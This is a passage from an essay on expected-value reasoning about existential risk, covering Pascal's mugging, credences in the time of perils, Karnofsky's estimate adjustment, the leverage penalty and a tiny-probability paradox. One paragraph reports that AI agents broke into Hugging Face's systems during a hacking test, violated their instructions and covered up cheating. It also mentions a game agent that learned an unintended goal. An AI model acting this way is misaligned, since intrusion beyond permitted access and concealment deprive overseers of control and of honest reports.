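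*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* shows how large V can be made. It accepts that Thorstad's criticisms might make the work a hundred times less valuable, but argues that a factor of 100 is negligible next to 10⁵². It also calls 10⁵² an extreme underestimate, because our descendants might find a way to double the number of happy minds each time they add a fixed amount of energy, and so reach two to the power of a quadrillion. If the chance of this is one in a trillion, a figure the post uses only for illustration, the expected number of minds has about 300 trillion digits, and lowering the chance to one in 10¹⁰⁰ would remove only 88 of them.

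No evidence about the future could make much difference to a number like that. Some defenders of existential-risk work also dislike this kind of argument. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* warns against arguing that the future is so vast that one can more or less ignore the probability.

A better reply is that nobody needs to know V exactly. For a project that costs C dollars, the break-even payoff is

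V = C / ($4,000 × Δp)

and the project beats bednets if its expected payoff is higher than that. For the $1 billion project, a Δp of 10⁻³ gives a break-even payoff of 250 million lives, which is fewer than the population of the United States. A Δp of 10⁻⁸ raises it to 2.5 × 10¹³ lives. Someone confident that humanity will have a long future on Earth can accept that, since Newberry's scenario for Earth contains 10¹⁴. A Δp of 10⁻²⁰ raises it to 2.5 × 10²⁵, which requires at least a fair chance that people or digital minds will fill the Solar System. Anyone who follows Thorstad in assuming a constant risk of 20% per century, with ten billion people in each, gets a V of 5 × 10¹⁰. That is plenty if Δp is 10⁻³ and hopelessly short if it is 10⁻⁸.

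This makes disagreement about V easier to manage, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of a trillion may still be on the same side of the threshold. It also shows that a free choice of V weakens the argument most when Δp is tiny, since defenders who can show that Δp is large have little need for a huge V.

V does not affect the choice between two projects that reduce the risk of the same catastrophe. Suppose one costs $10 million and lowers the risk of a pandemic that kills everyone by two in a million, while another costs $30 million and lowers the same risk by three in a million. The cheaper project removes twice as much risk per dollar, so it does twice as much good per dollar whether V is 8 billion or 10⁵⁰. A foundation that has already decided to spend its money on preventing pandemics can therefore rank its applicants without estimating V. It would need V again if one of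 the projects also affected how good the future would be, as the authoritarian world government in the previous section did. The foundation's decision to fund pandemic work instead of bednets also depended on V, and comparing projects within the field cannot justify that decision.

### Infinite payoffs

If V has no upper limit, it may seem simplest to call it infinite. *Contra Thorstad* does so, on the grounds that there is some chance our descendants will learn to create infinitely many happy minds, and that any chance of this above zero makes the expected number infinite. As in Pascal's wager, an infinite payoff beats every finite stake, but it does nothing to separate two options that could both lead to it:

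0.1 × ∞ = ∞

10⁻²⁰ × ∞ = ∞

One commenter on the post pointed out that every option has infinite expected value, because there is some chance of infinite value whether or not a person takes a given action. A country that cancels its asteroid search may still have an infinite future. So may one that buys bednets, since a child it saves might grow up to make the crucial discovery. Premise 5 requires the work to have a greater expected value than the alternatives, but if all the expected values are infinite, none is greater than another. Subtracting one from another does not help, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

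The philosopher Alan Hájek raises the same objection to Pascal's wager. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, you halve your chance of an infinite reward, but the expected value is still infinite. It is also infinite if you wager for God only after winning the lottery, or if you do nothing and rely on the small chance that you will come to believe anyway. Pascal's calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering for God outright.

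Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies Pascal's reasoning to the view that AI is too dangerous to create. In this version the infinite quantity is a loss, and a danger counts only above some threshold of plausibility. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth might fall below the threshold, while the danger from AI might not. The threshold excludes the least plausible dangers, but a danger just above it still counts exactly as much as one that is nearly certain. If the threshold were one in a thousand, a policy that cut the danger from 90% to 1% would be worth no more than doing nothing, since the expected loss would be infinite either way.

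Even a game with only finite prizes can have an infinite expected value. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays the player 2 roubles if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The game is worth

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal has paid a million roubles to play and come away with four. Their mugger uses the same kind of sum. Pascal tries to protect himself by trusting the mugger less as the promises grow. He assigns a probability of 1/2ˣ to the mugger promising x days of bliss, and a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) to him delivering them if he does. This makes the offer worth roughly a billionth of a day. The mugger then announces that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently making the same promise. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, and the sum over all values of x becomes infinite.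 Pascal puts the chance that the colleagues are serious at one in 10¹⁸, but the total is still infinite after he divides it by 10¹⁸.

The usual response is to replace infinity with a finite figure that is probably too low. If the work is better than the alternatives when V is 10¹⁴ lives, adding more possible lives will not change that unless the additions favour the alternatives more. This reasoning is sound, but it requires a lower bound on the expected payoff, not just on what one kind of future would contain. Bostrom's 10⁵², for example, describes only a civilisation of software minds, so we must still multiply it by q.

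Someone who wants to include infinite futures could instead rank options by how likely an infinite good is under each one. This makes the options comparable again, but the slightest increase in that likelihood then outweighs any finite amount of suffering.

### Many gods and many muggers

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager that "An imam could say just the same." The New Republic quotes him at the start of a review of *The God Test*, Robert Wright's book about AI, and then describes a modern counterpart to the wager, "Roko's basilisk", which a user of the forum LessWrong thought up in the 2010s. In it, a future AI is generally benevolent but eternally tortures the people who failed to help create it. Someone who took this seriously would want to speed up AI development, while someone who feared that AI would destroy an infinitely valuable future would want to slow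 it down. Both want to avoid an unlimited loss, so the size of the loss cannot settle which of them is right.

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which defends AI safety on other grounds, raises this objection to arguments based on the very long-term future. Suppose that septillions (10²⁴) of beings might live one day, and that someone's career has a one in a sextillion (10²¹) chance of improving their lives. The expected benefit is then 1,000 beings for each septillion, which may seem enough to justify the career. But if chances that small count, the essay argues, then so do all sorts of other extremely unlikely possibilities, including that the same career makes those beings' lives worse.

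Hiller and Hasan turn this into a solution to Pascal's mugging. In their version, a stranger interrupts to suggest that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to hand over his wallet. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal cannot see why it is any less likely than the mugger's own story. On the figures from Bostrom's dialogue, each story has an expected value of 100 happy days. The two cancel, so Pascal keeps his wallet for the one happy day it would buy.

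On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to one remote possibility and leaving its mirror image out of the calculation. Hiller and Hasan claim that a person may leave out a set of remote outcomes on one side if a set on the other side has the same probabilities and rewards. They do not think that people should ignore small probabilities in general. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, there is a minute chance that it will grow wings in the mugger's house and land in the sink, but there is the same chance that it will land in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it.

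Pascal may even have evidence against the mugger's story. Hiller and Hasan point out that someone with magical powers would hardly need a stranger's wallet, so the request is a reason to doubt the powers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pascal starts with a credence of one in 10¹⁶ in the story, and thinks that a being with such powers is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary person to ask for wallets. By Bayes' rule, the request should lower his credence to about one in 10¹⁹. The expected value of the promised 10¹⁸ happy days is then a tenth of a happy day, which is worth less than the wallet.

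Evidence can also break the symmetry in favour of acting on a small probability. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal accepts that a single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a slight chance of making it better. The harm is more likely, so the two do not cancel, and he has a reason to avoid frivolous drives. The mugger then objects that any ordinary danger can be divided into tiny possibilities. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and the chance of each is vanishingly small. Pascal steps back anyway, because moving away makes all of these possibilities less likely and he knows of nothing it makes more likely that would offset this.

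When the rewards are huge, the "many muggers" reply works only if the opposing possibilities balance almost perfectly. If Pascal thought the friend's reward 98% as likely as the mugger's, the two promises would differ in expected value by two happy days, and he would have to hand over a wallet worth one. If the mugger raised his promise to 10³⁰ days and the probabilities stayed the same, a difference of one part in 10¹³ would be enough. Yudkowsky, who first posed the problem, did not think that opposite stories resolve it. Hiller and Hasan concede that some of the remote possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, but argue that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to value either set more highly. That is plausible for beings from the Seventh Dimension, about whom he knows nothing, but even weak evidence about one side would undermine this argument.

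Work on existential risk usually has some evidence of that kind. A telescope that finds an asteroid years ahead gives people time to respond, and nobody has proposed a comparable way in which not looking would protect them. For AI, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents violated their instructions and covered up cheating. It attributes this to impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and training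 that rewarded undetected cheating, and argues that people have read far too much into such episodes.

Either way, evidence like this is a reason to expect that research on controlling AI is more likely to reduce accidents than to cause them. It does not show how much more likely, or whether the world that survives will contain 10⁵⁰ happy lives. Someone can always reply with a story in which it contains 10⁵⁰ miserable ones. A defender who wants to use the large values of V therefore needs a separate reason to think that the far future will be good on balance. Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of the long-term dangers in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* do cancel out, but they leave their reasons for another occasion.

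### What it would demand of people now alive

If these objections fail, the argument proves more than most of its defenders want. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they say the longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe is worth extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

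Suppose a policy would kill 80 million people, 1% of everyone alive. If V is 8 billion, the policy would have to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point to be worth it. If V is 10¹⁶, a reduction of eight in a billion would be enough, and if V is 10⁵⁰, a reduction of 8 × 10⁻⁴³ would be.

Shulman and Thornley's examples are less violent. A government that accepted the argument could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that posed even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently isolated and train to rebuild civilisation. It could pay other countries to let it monitor their water for new pathogens. To fund all this quickly, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on whatever has little effect on existential risk, including pensions, many kinds of medical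 care, parks and sport. Very cautious regulation might also delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. Most voters care somewhat about whether future generations exist, but not nearly enough to accept these sacrifices.

They also warn against a subtler way to reach the same conclusion. An advocate might include all future generations when calculating the cost of saving a life, then compare that cost with what governments ordinarily pay. For example, a programme might cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. If V is 10¹⁶, it would save 100 million lives in expectation at $10,000 each, which looks cheap next to the millions of dollars per life that American agencies are willing to spend. But it would save only about three, in expectation,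 of the 330 million Americans who would pay for it.

One reply is that morality includes side constraints, which are rules against certain acts however good the results. A rule against killing innocent people would forbid a government to kill 80 million of them for a slightly safer future. Side constraints are a much weaker reply to Shulman and Thornley's examples. Governments tax people and cut budgets all the time, and hardly anyone thinks a higher sales tax violates a right in the way that killing does. A rule against killing also applies less clearly to a government that lets people die by closing hospitals to pay for bunkers.

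Another reply is that nobody has to be a perfect altruist. A donor can decide to give away 10% of her income and keep the rest with a clear conscience. This limits her sacrifice, but if V is 10⁵⁰, the argument still implies that the entire 10% should go to existential risk and none to bednets. So she still has to decide how far to trust the large values of V.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a more drastic suggestion. If ranking options by expected value obliges people to devote every decision, however small, to the long-term future, perhaps they should stop ranking options that way, which would mean giving up premise 4. Hiller and Hasan disagree, partly because they expect some of the remote possibilities to cancel out before the demands become so severe.

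Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments instead count the deaths that a catastrophe would cause among people alive in the next few years, and value them by what citizens will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Citizens would then seldom have to pay much more than is in their own interest. This method avoids the overshoot by leaving out the enormous V, yet they expect such a policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. It would mainly disadvantage projects that do little for the present generation, such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a collapse. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund those too, but only as far as living citizens are willing to pay for them.

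## Whether a modest probability can be assumed for a huge payoff

Governments that follow Shulman and Thornley can leave the enormous V out of their calculations, but anyone who includes it has to say how much credence, q, it deserves. Bostrom gave his estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being right, and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses 0.01%. These probabilities still leave 10⁵⁰ and 10⁴⁸ lives in expectation, although both sound cautious, since most people would say they disbelieve a claim to which they give a 1% chance. Neither probability is based on a measurement.

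### One credible model

Chappell, who argued that a 1% baseline risk from AI is enough to warrant precautions, makes a similar claim about the payoff in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. Suppose you are 99% confident in a model of the future on which survival secures 10¹⁰ lives, and you give the remaining 1% to a model on which it secures 10¹⁶. The expected payoff is

0.99 × 10¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ lives

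The low-stakes model you believe contributes about a ten-thousandth of that total. Even if you became 99.9% confident in it, the total would still be 10¹³. So to show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that the high-stakes model is, as Chappell puts it, "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". It isn't enough to show that the actual stakes are very probably low.

He builds on a 2010 argument by Toby Ord and colleagues about very small estimates of risk. If a model puts the probability of an event at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and a 10% chance of the event if it is, then the overall probability is about one in a thousand. That is a million times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is flawed.

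Chappell thinks other philosophers have neglected this point. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Chappell replies that a hypothesis can still dominate the expected value even if it is probably false and the arguments for it are inconclusive. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists consider the best long-term projects at most ten times better than the near-term benchmark, while others say 10,000 times or more. Chappell wonders how many of the lower figures come from people who calculated with their single best guess instead of averaging over every model they take seriously.

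His rule has an exception for cases where an equally large possible loss offsets the possible gain. If there is a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ happy lives and a 0.9% chance of 10¹⁶ equally miserable ones, the net expectation is 10¹³ happy lives, a tenth of the expectation from the good scenario alone.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad replied on Reflective Altruism in December 2025. He had argued that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with, and that nobody has given enough evidence to change that. Defenders respond with what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". They don't dispute either point, but assign the claim a small, non-negligible probability and point out that this is all they need.

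One trouble with assuming a modest probability for a huge payoff is that anyone can do the same for an absurd hypothesis. Thorstad offers the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which somebody ties up all future people and makes them listen to Christmas carols without end, and a variant in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living thing for ages. One could reply by positing a kindly dictator called Darryl, much as Pascal's wager can be met with rival gods, but this "naming game" would never end. The sensible reply is that the time of carols is wildly implausible. Thorstad argues that defenders of the time of perils must then argue for the plausibility of their own hypothesis.

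Thorstad also thinks that tiny probabilities are normal for claims about the far future. He would not hesitate to give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless detailed stories about the next billion years are possible, and at most one can be true, so nearly all of them must have minute probabilities. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support very large payoffs combine the claims that existential risk is now around 10% to 20% a century, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

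The mathematics is right, but it applies less to the time of perils than to the carols. How small a probability is depends on how finely one divides up the future. A particular person is certain to die, but the chance that they will die at 3.14 pm on a particular Tuesday is tiny. Very few detailed stories about the future include the carols. A large V requires only that the risk becomes low enough and stays there, whatever the date or cause, and a great many stories would satisfy that.

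Listing four claims does not show that their combined probability is negligible either. If each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, all four together have a 0.8% chance. At 10% each, the chance is one in 10,000. It falls to 10⁻¹⁵ only if each has a chance of about one in 5,600, and being that sure each claim is false would require a strong argument.

A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* tried to show that the believer in the time of perils is the overconfident one. If one person gives the hypothesis a probability of 10% and another gives it 10⁻²⁰, the second seems far too sure. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century from now, given that it survives until then, the sceptic can say one in 1,000, while the believer seems committed to a minute probability. Chappell replied that the believer could also say one in 1,000 and expect the risk to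 fall afterwards, perhaps by half each century. The commenter pointed out that halving would bring the risk to about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th century, which again looks overconfident, but then withdrew the objection. The risk could fall more slowly, in proportion to the number of centuries survived.

The calculation supports the retraction. If the risk is one in 1,000 in the 50th century and halves each time the number of centuries doubles, a civilisation that reaches the 50th century has about a 54% chance of lasting a billion years. By the end, its risk is five in a billion per century, which is reasonable for a civilisation that has survived ten million centuries. But if the risk in the 50th century is one in 50, roughly what someone might guess if they knew only that humanity had lasted 50 centuries, the same rate of decline gives about a five in a million chance of lasting a billion years.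 Two unremarkable guesses about the 50th century thus give answers that differ by a factor of 100,000. Even the lower answer is billions of times higher than 10⁻¹⁵, but both assume that humanity reaches the 50th century.

### What Chappell and Thorstad disagree about

In the comments under the Reflective Altruism post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He wrote that he had mainly wanted to explain how expected value works, with illustrative numbers that would suffice for anyone whose starting credences were close to his own. He was not trying to persuade someone who considers the time of perils negligibly likely. He said he had already allowed for mirror-image scenarios, and he did not find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. He added that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive in his paper, which is a much weaker claim than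 calling its probability negligible. Another commenter doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood expected value, and thought the dispute must be about whether the time of perils deserves a very low credence. If "very low" meant less than about one in 10,000, that commenter would probably side with Chappell.

Thorstad's own model can show how low the credence would have to be. If the risk is 20% in every later century, a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, the same cut is worth about 160,000v.

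| Credence in the time of perils | Expected value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1v |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1v |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.7v |
| 1% | about 1,600v |

The two possibilities contribute equally when the credence is about one in 1.6 million. Chappell and Thorstad would presumably both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the hypothesis's probability is above or below that figure, and about what credence to start from before hearing any arguments. Thorstad thinks the default credence in a bold claim about the far future is trivial, so its defenders need to argue for it. Chappell treats the time of perils as credible enough to count unless someone shows that its probability is vanishingly small. He accepts that some credences can be that small, and is inclined to dismiss Pascal's muggers on those grounds.

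Chappell is right that the conclusion in Thorstad's paper does not follow from the time of perils hypothesis being "probably false". But Chappell also writes that the hypothesis "can (and should)" shape people's judgments of expected value. That requires a credence well above one in a million, and he gives no evidence for such a credence in his post.

On this question, his position is still easier to defend. Someone who puts the probability below one in a million must be extremely confident that no technology or institution will ever make civilisation safe, and nobody has observed other civilisations that could support such confidence. A payoff of 10⁵² lives is different because it would still dominate the calculation at probabilities far below one in a million, and ignorance is no reason to choose one of those probabilities over another.

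### Using a small credence more than once

Thorstad's strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes", is to collect many objections that each remove a few orders of magnitude from the expected value of longtermist work. He doesn't claim that any one of them defeats longtermism. A defender who answers each with "but there is at least a 1% chance that you are wrong" has to multiply those chances. Two independent 1% chances multiply to 10⁻⁴, and twelve multiply to 10⁻²⁴.

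| Number of 1% credences | Combined credence | Left of 10¹⁶ lives | Left of 10⁵² lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁰ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁴⁸ |
| 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10²⁸ |

The $1 billion project that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ beats bednets if the expected payoff is above 2.5 × 10¹³ lives. With a payoff of 10¹⁶ lives, the project still beats bednets if it relies on one claim with a credence of 1%, but not if it relies on two. With a payoff of 10⁵² lives, it can rely on all twelve, and the expected payoff is still more than a hundred trillion times the threshold.

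The larger payoff, 10⁵² lives, also has to be given a probability, even if it looks like the safer assumption. Unlike Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, it requires that our descendants settle much of the reachable universe, that computers can run minds, that those minds' experiences count, and that our descendants choose to create them in astronomical numbers. If each of these four claims has an independent 1% chance of being true, the expected payoff falls from 10⁵² to 10⁴⁴ lives.

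That is still 10²⁸ times larger than the estimate for Earth. It would take eighteen independent claims, each with a 1% probability, to offset the whole increase from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵², and it is hard to think of that many. Discounting for such claims therefore works well against the moderate payoffs that many longtermists use, but poorly against the largest ones.

The claims also depend on one another. A civilisation that can run one mind on a computer can probably run many. If two claims each have a 1% chance of being true, but the second is 50% likely once the first is true, the chance that both are true is 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If existential risk is high today because technology is powerful, that is some evidence against a safe future with more powerful technology.

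Thorstad objects that longtermists repeatedly assume a modest probability for a huge payoff without adding up how much this reduces the expected value. *Contra Thorstad*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, made this move for the time of perils and for population estimates. Three days later, Bentham's Bulldog made it for ethics, arguing that anyone unsure whether fanaticism is correct should mostly act as a fanatic. "Twice in a week?" Thorstad asks. "That's how you go bankrupt." The reductions matter even more in arguments about what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes can outweigh competing considerations, such as a person's right to pursue their own projects, provided there are no serious side constraints. This argument requires long-term work to be much better than the alternatives. If it must be a thousand times better, the minimum probability the argument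 needs is a thousand times higher than if long-term work only had to be better.

### Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates

To reject arguments that rest on the largest payoffs, a critic needs a reason to assign lower probabilities to larger claimed payoffs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed one in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued partly against the claim that charities working against human extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" gives them the highest expected value.

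His first example is a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars, which is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handled a similar problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what one believes before seeing the evidence.

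Estimates of how much good a charity does don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the size of their likely error instead. He assumes that the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate X has an error with standard deviation ε, then Bayes' rule gives

adjusted value = (μ/σ² + X/ε²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/ε²)

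This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula at GiveWell's request.

Karnofsky applies it to Pascal's mugging by measuring value in units in which the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger's claim is so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself, so ε = X and the formula becomes

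(1/X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

For X above 1, this falls as X rises, so a threat to harm 100 people should worry you less than a threat to harm one. The table compares this result with a fixed error of 1, and with the common concession that an estimate is "99.99% likely to be wrong", which multiplies the estimate by 0.0001.

| Estimate (X) | Error equal to X | Error fixed at 1 | "99.99% likely to be wrong" |
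|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 100 |

Karnofsky objects to the method in the last column because it applies the same discount however extravagant the claim is. A discount of 99.99% is too large for an estimate of 10 and far too small for an estimate of a million. The same objection applies to Bostrom's 1% credence in 10⁵² lives.

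The adjusted value falls because the error grows with the claim. An estimate of a million that could be off by a million gives you almost no information, so you fall back on your prior, whose mean is zero. With a fixed error, as in the third column, the adjusted value keeps rising as the claim grows. An error as large as the estimate is reasonable for 10⁵² lives, since the true number could easily be zero, but it is too pessimistic for an estimate of asteroid impacts based on crater counts, for example.

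Better evidence can also undo the adjustment, but slowly. If n independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, the adjusted value is nX/(n + X²). For X = 10, a hundred such estimates bring the adjusted value up to only 5, half the original estimate. Karnofsky therefore puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

The shape of the prior matters as much as the error. On a normal prior, the chance that an action is more than ten standard deviations better than average is about one in 10²³. Most of what people do has small effects, so saving a drowning child could easily be that far above average, yet people do sometimes save drowning children. Toby Ord raised a related objection in the comments on GiveWell's post. He accepted the principle, which also implies that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next.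 But he denied that the right prior for Pascal's mugging is normal, or even log-normal (a distribution in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve).

A small change in the prior can greatly change the adjusted value. Karnofsky's formula reduces an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 to 0.001. If you give his prior 99% and a wider one, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the other 1%, the adjusted value becomes about 4.5. That is thousands of times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the wider prior. This applies Chappell's argument about models of the future to priors. The effect fades for much larger estimates because the wider prior is also normal.

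The adjusted value need not shrink as the claim grows if the prior is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much less rare. Suppose every action has a value of at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/√x. An estimate of a million with an error of a million then has an adjusted value of about 2,000, and larger estimates have larger adjusted values. But that prior has an infinite mean, so someone who held it would expect infinite value from an action before hearing any claim about it, which is a good reason to reject the prior. Under less extreme priors with a finite mean, the adjusted value settles near that mean as the claim grows.

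Karnofsky's formula is therefore a good argument against applying the same discount to every rough estimate, but it can't show that the far future has little expected value, because that would require knowing the right prior. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can usefully write down a prior for charity, and he says he trusts his intuitions about these cases more than the formula.

### The leverage penalty

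The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for scepticism that does not depend on a bell curve. If one person controls the fate of N others, hardly anyone can be that person, so before you look at the evidence, your chance of being that person is about 1 in N. Multiplying that chance by the N lives at stake gives an expected value of about one life, whether N is a thousand or 10⁵⁰, so a mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat.

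Yudkowsky examines this "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*. He worries that refusing to believe in very large effects could require a person to reject good evidence, including well-designed physics experiments, merely because it implied that humanity could have a vast number of descendants. The size of the problem depends on N. Offsetting a penalty of 10⁻⁵⁰ takes about 166 successive pieces of evidence that each double the odds. Ordinary observation can provide that much evidence. The order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet anyone who looks through the pack can be nearly certain of it within a minute. But nobody could gather enough evidence to offset the penalty for 3^^^^3 people.

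Hanson's version lets evidence count in proportion to its strength, so it doesn't reject the mugger's claim outright. Suppose the mugger does something that is a million times likelier if he is honest than if he is lying. If he claims to control 10⁵⁰ lives, the chance that he is honest is still only about 10⁻⁴⁴, but the expected number of lives at stake is now a million. This implies that you should be almost certain he is lying, yet take his demand as seriously as a guaranteed way to save a million people. Yudkowsky calls this an "odd mental state" and finds it unsatisfactory. Even so, he can think of no better prior than one that combines the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity.

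The people with leverage over existential risk are everyone alive now. If 10¹⁶ people will follow us, the 8 billion alive today are about one in 1.25 million of the total. A leverage penalty of that size cuts the expected payoff from 10¹⁶ lives to 8 billion, and the corresponding penalty cuts 10⁵² lives to 8 billion as well. Without further evidence, the full penalty reduces every estimate of V to roughly the number of people now alive.

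But somebody has to live early in history. Perhaps five million people were alive 10,000 years ago, and about a hundred billion have been born since. By the same reasoning, those five million would have put the chance of so many successors at about one in 20,000, and they would have been wrong. A defender of the rule can reply that most people who ever live would be right to apply it, and that the first few are just unlucky.

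People today also know that if there is a long future, they live early in it. The Sun has billions of years left and nobody has settled another planet. But we would observe the same things if humanity were about to die out, so these observations help less than they seem to. To offset the penalty, we need evidence that is much more likely if the future is long than if it is short. The discovery of habitable planets is some evidence of that kind, but it is surely not a million times more likely if the future is long.

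Whether the leverage penalty applies depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. The appendix to *Contra Thorstad* discusses a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, under which the probability that you exist is proportional to the number of people you might have been. On that principle, a history with a million times as many people gets a million times more support from your existence, which exactly cancels the penalty. The principle also has the strange consequence that your existence is infinitely strong evidence that the universe contains infinitely many people.

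*Contra Thorstad* also objects to any rule that makes a payoff's probability fall in proportion to its size. The philosopher Michael Huemer tried to resolve the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with infinite expected value, by pointing out that the larger the prize, the less likely the host is to be able to pay it. *Contra Thorstad* replies that a one-in-a-million chance of a host who can pay every prize makes the game's expected value infinite again. Similarly, suppose you are 99% sure that the leverage penalty is right. If it is wrong, and a payoff of 10⁵² lives then deserves a credence of 0.01%, the remaining 1% contributes 10⁴⁶ lives to the expected value.

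A supporter of the penalty can answer that q should already include every doubt about how to set it, so no 1% is left over. That is fair, but to keep the contribution from 10⁵² lives down to 8 billion, the supporter's credence that the penalty is mistaken must be below about one in 10³⁸, and nobody should be that sure of a theory of anthropic reasoning. Yet a person who accepts this objection has to base every decision on the theory with the largest payoff, however little they believe it, unless some probabilities are too small to count in full.

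## Whether very small probabilities should count in full

By expected value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth the same as saving one life for certain. Under Premise 4, people should rank their options by expected value, so anyone who accepts it must accept comparisons like this however small the probability gets. Many people would rather reject the premise, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative has serious drawbacks.

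### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God visits you on your deathbed and gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, and you accept. His next ticket is good for 100 years and works with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each trade makes the payoff ten times larger and multiplies the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life with about a 2 in 10²² chance of working, and you die that night.

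Each trade looked excellent, yet together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any view about such trades must have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff so large that the small chance of it is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
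- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If timidity is false, a large enough payoff can always compensate for a slight fall in probability, so a finite series of improvements can lead from a guaranteed payoff to a larger one with any probability above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last option in the series is better than the first, which is recklessness. Expected value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper limit.

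A familiar objection to giving up transitivity is that you could keep losing money for nothing. Suppose you prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before but also prefer the first to the last. You would pay a penny for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then be willing to repeat the whole series. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, although they think it fair to take non-transitivity more seriously in light of their paradox.

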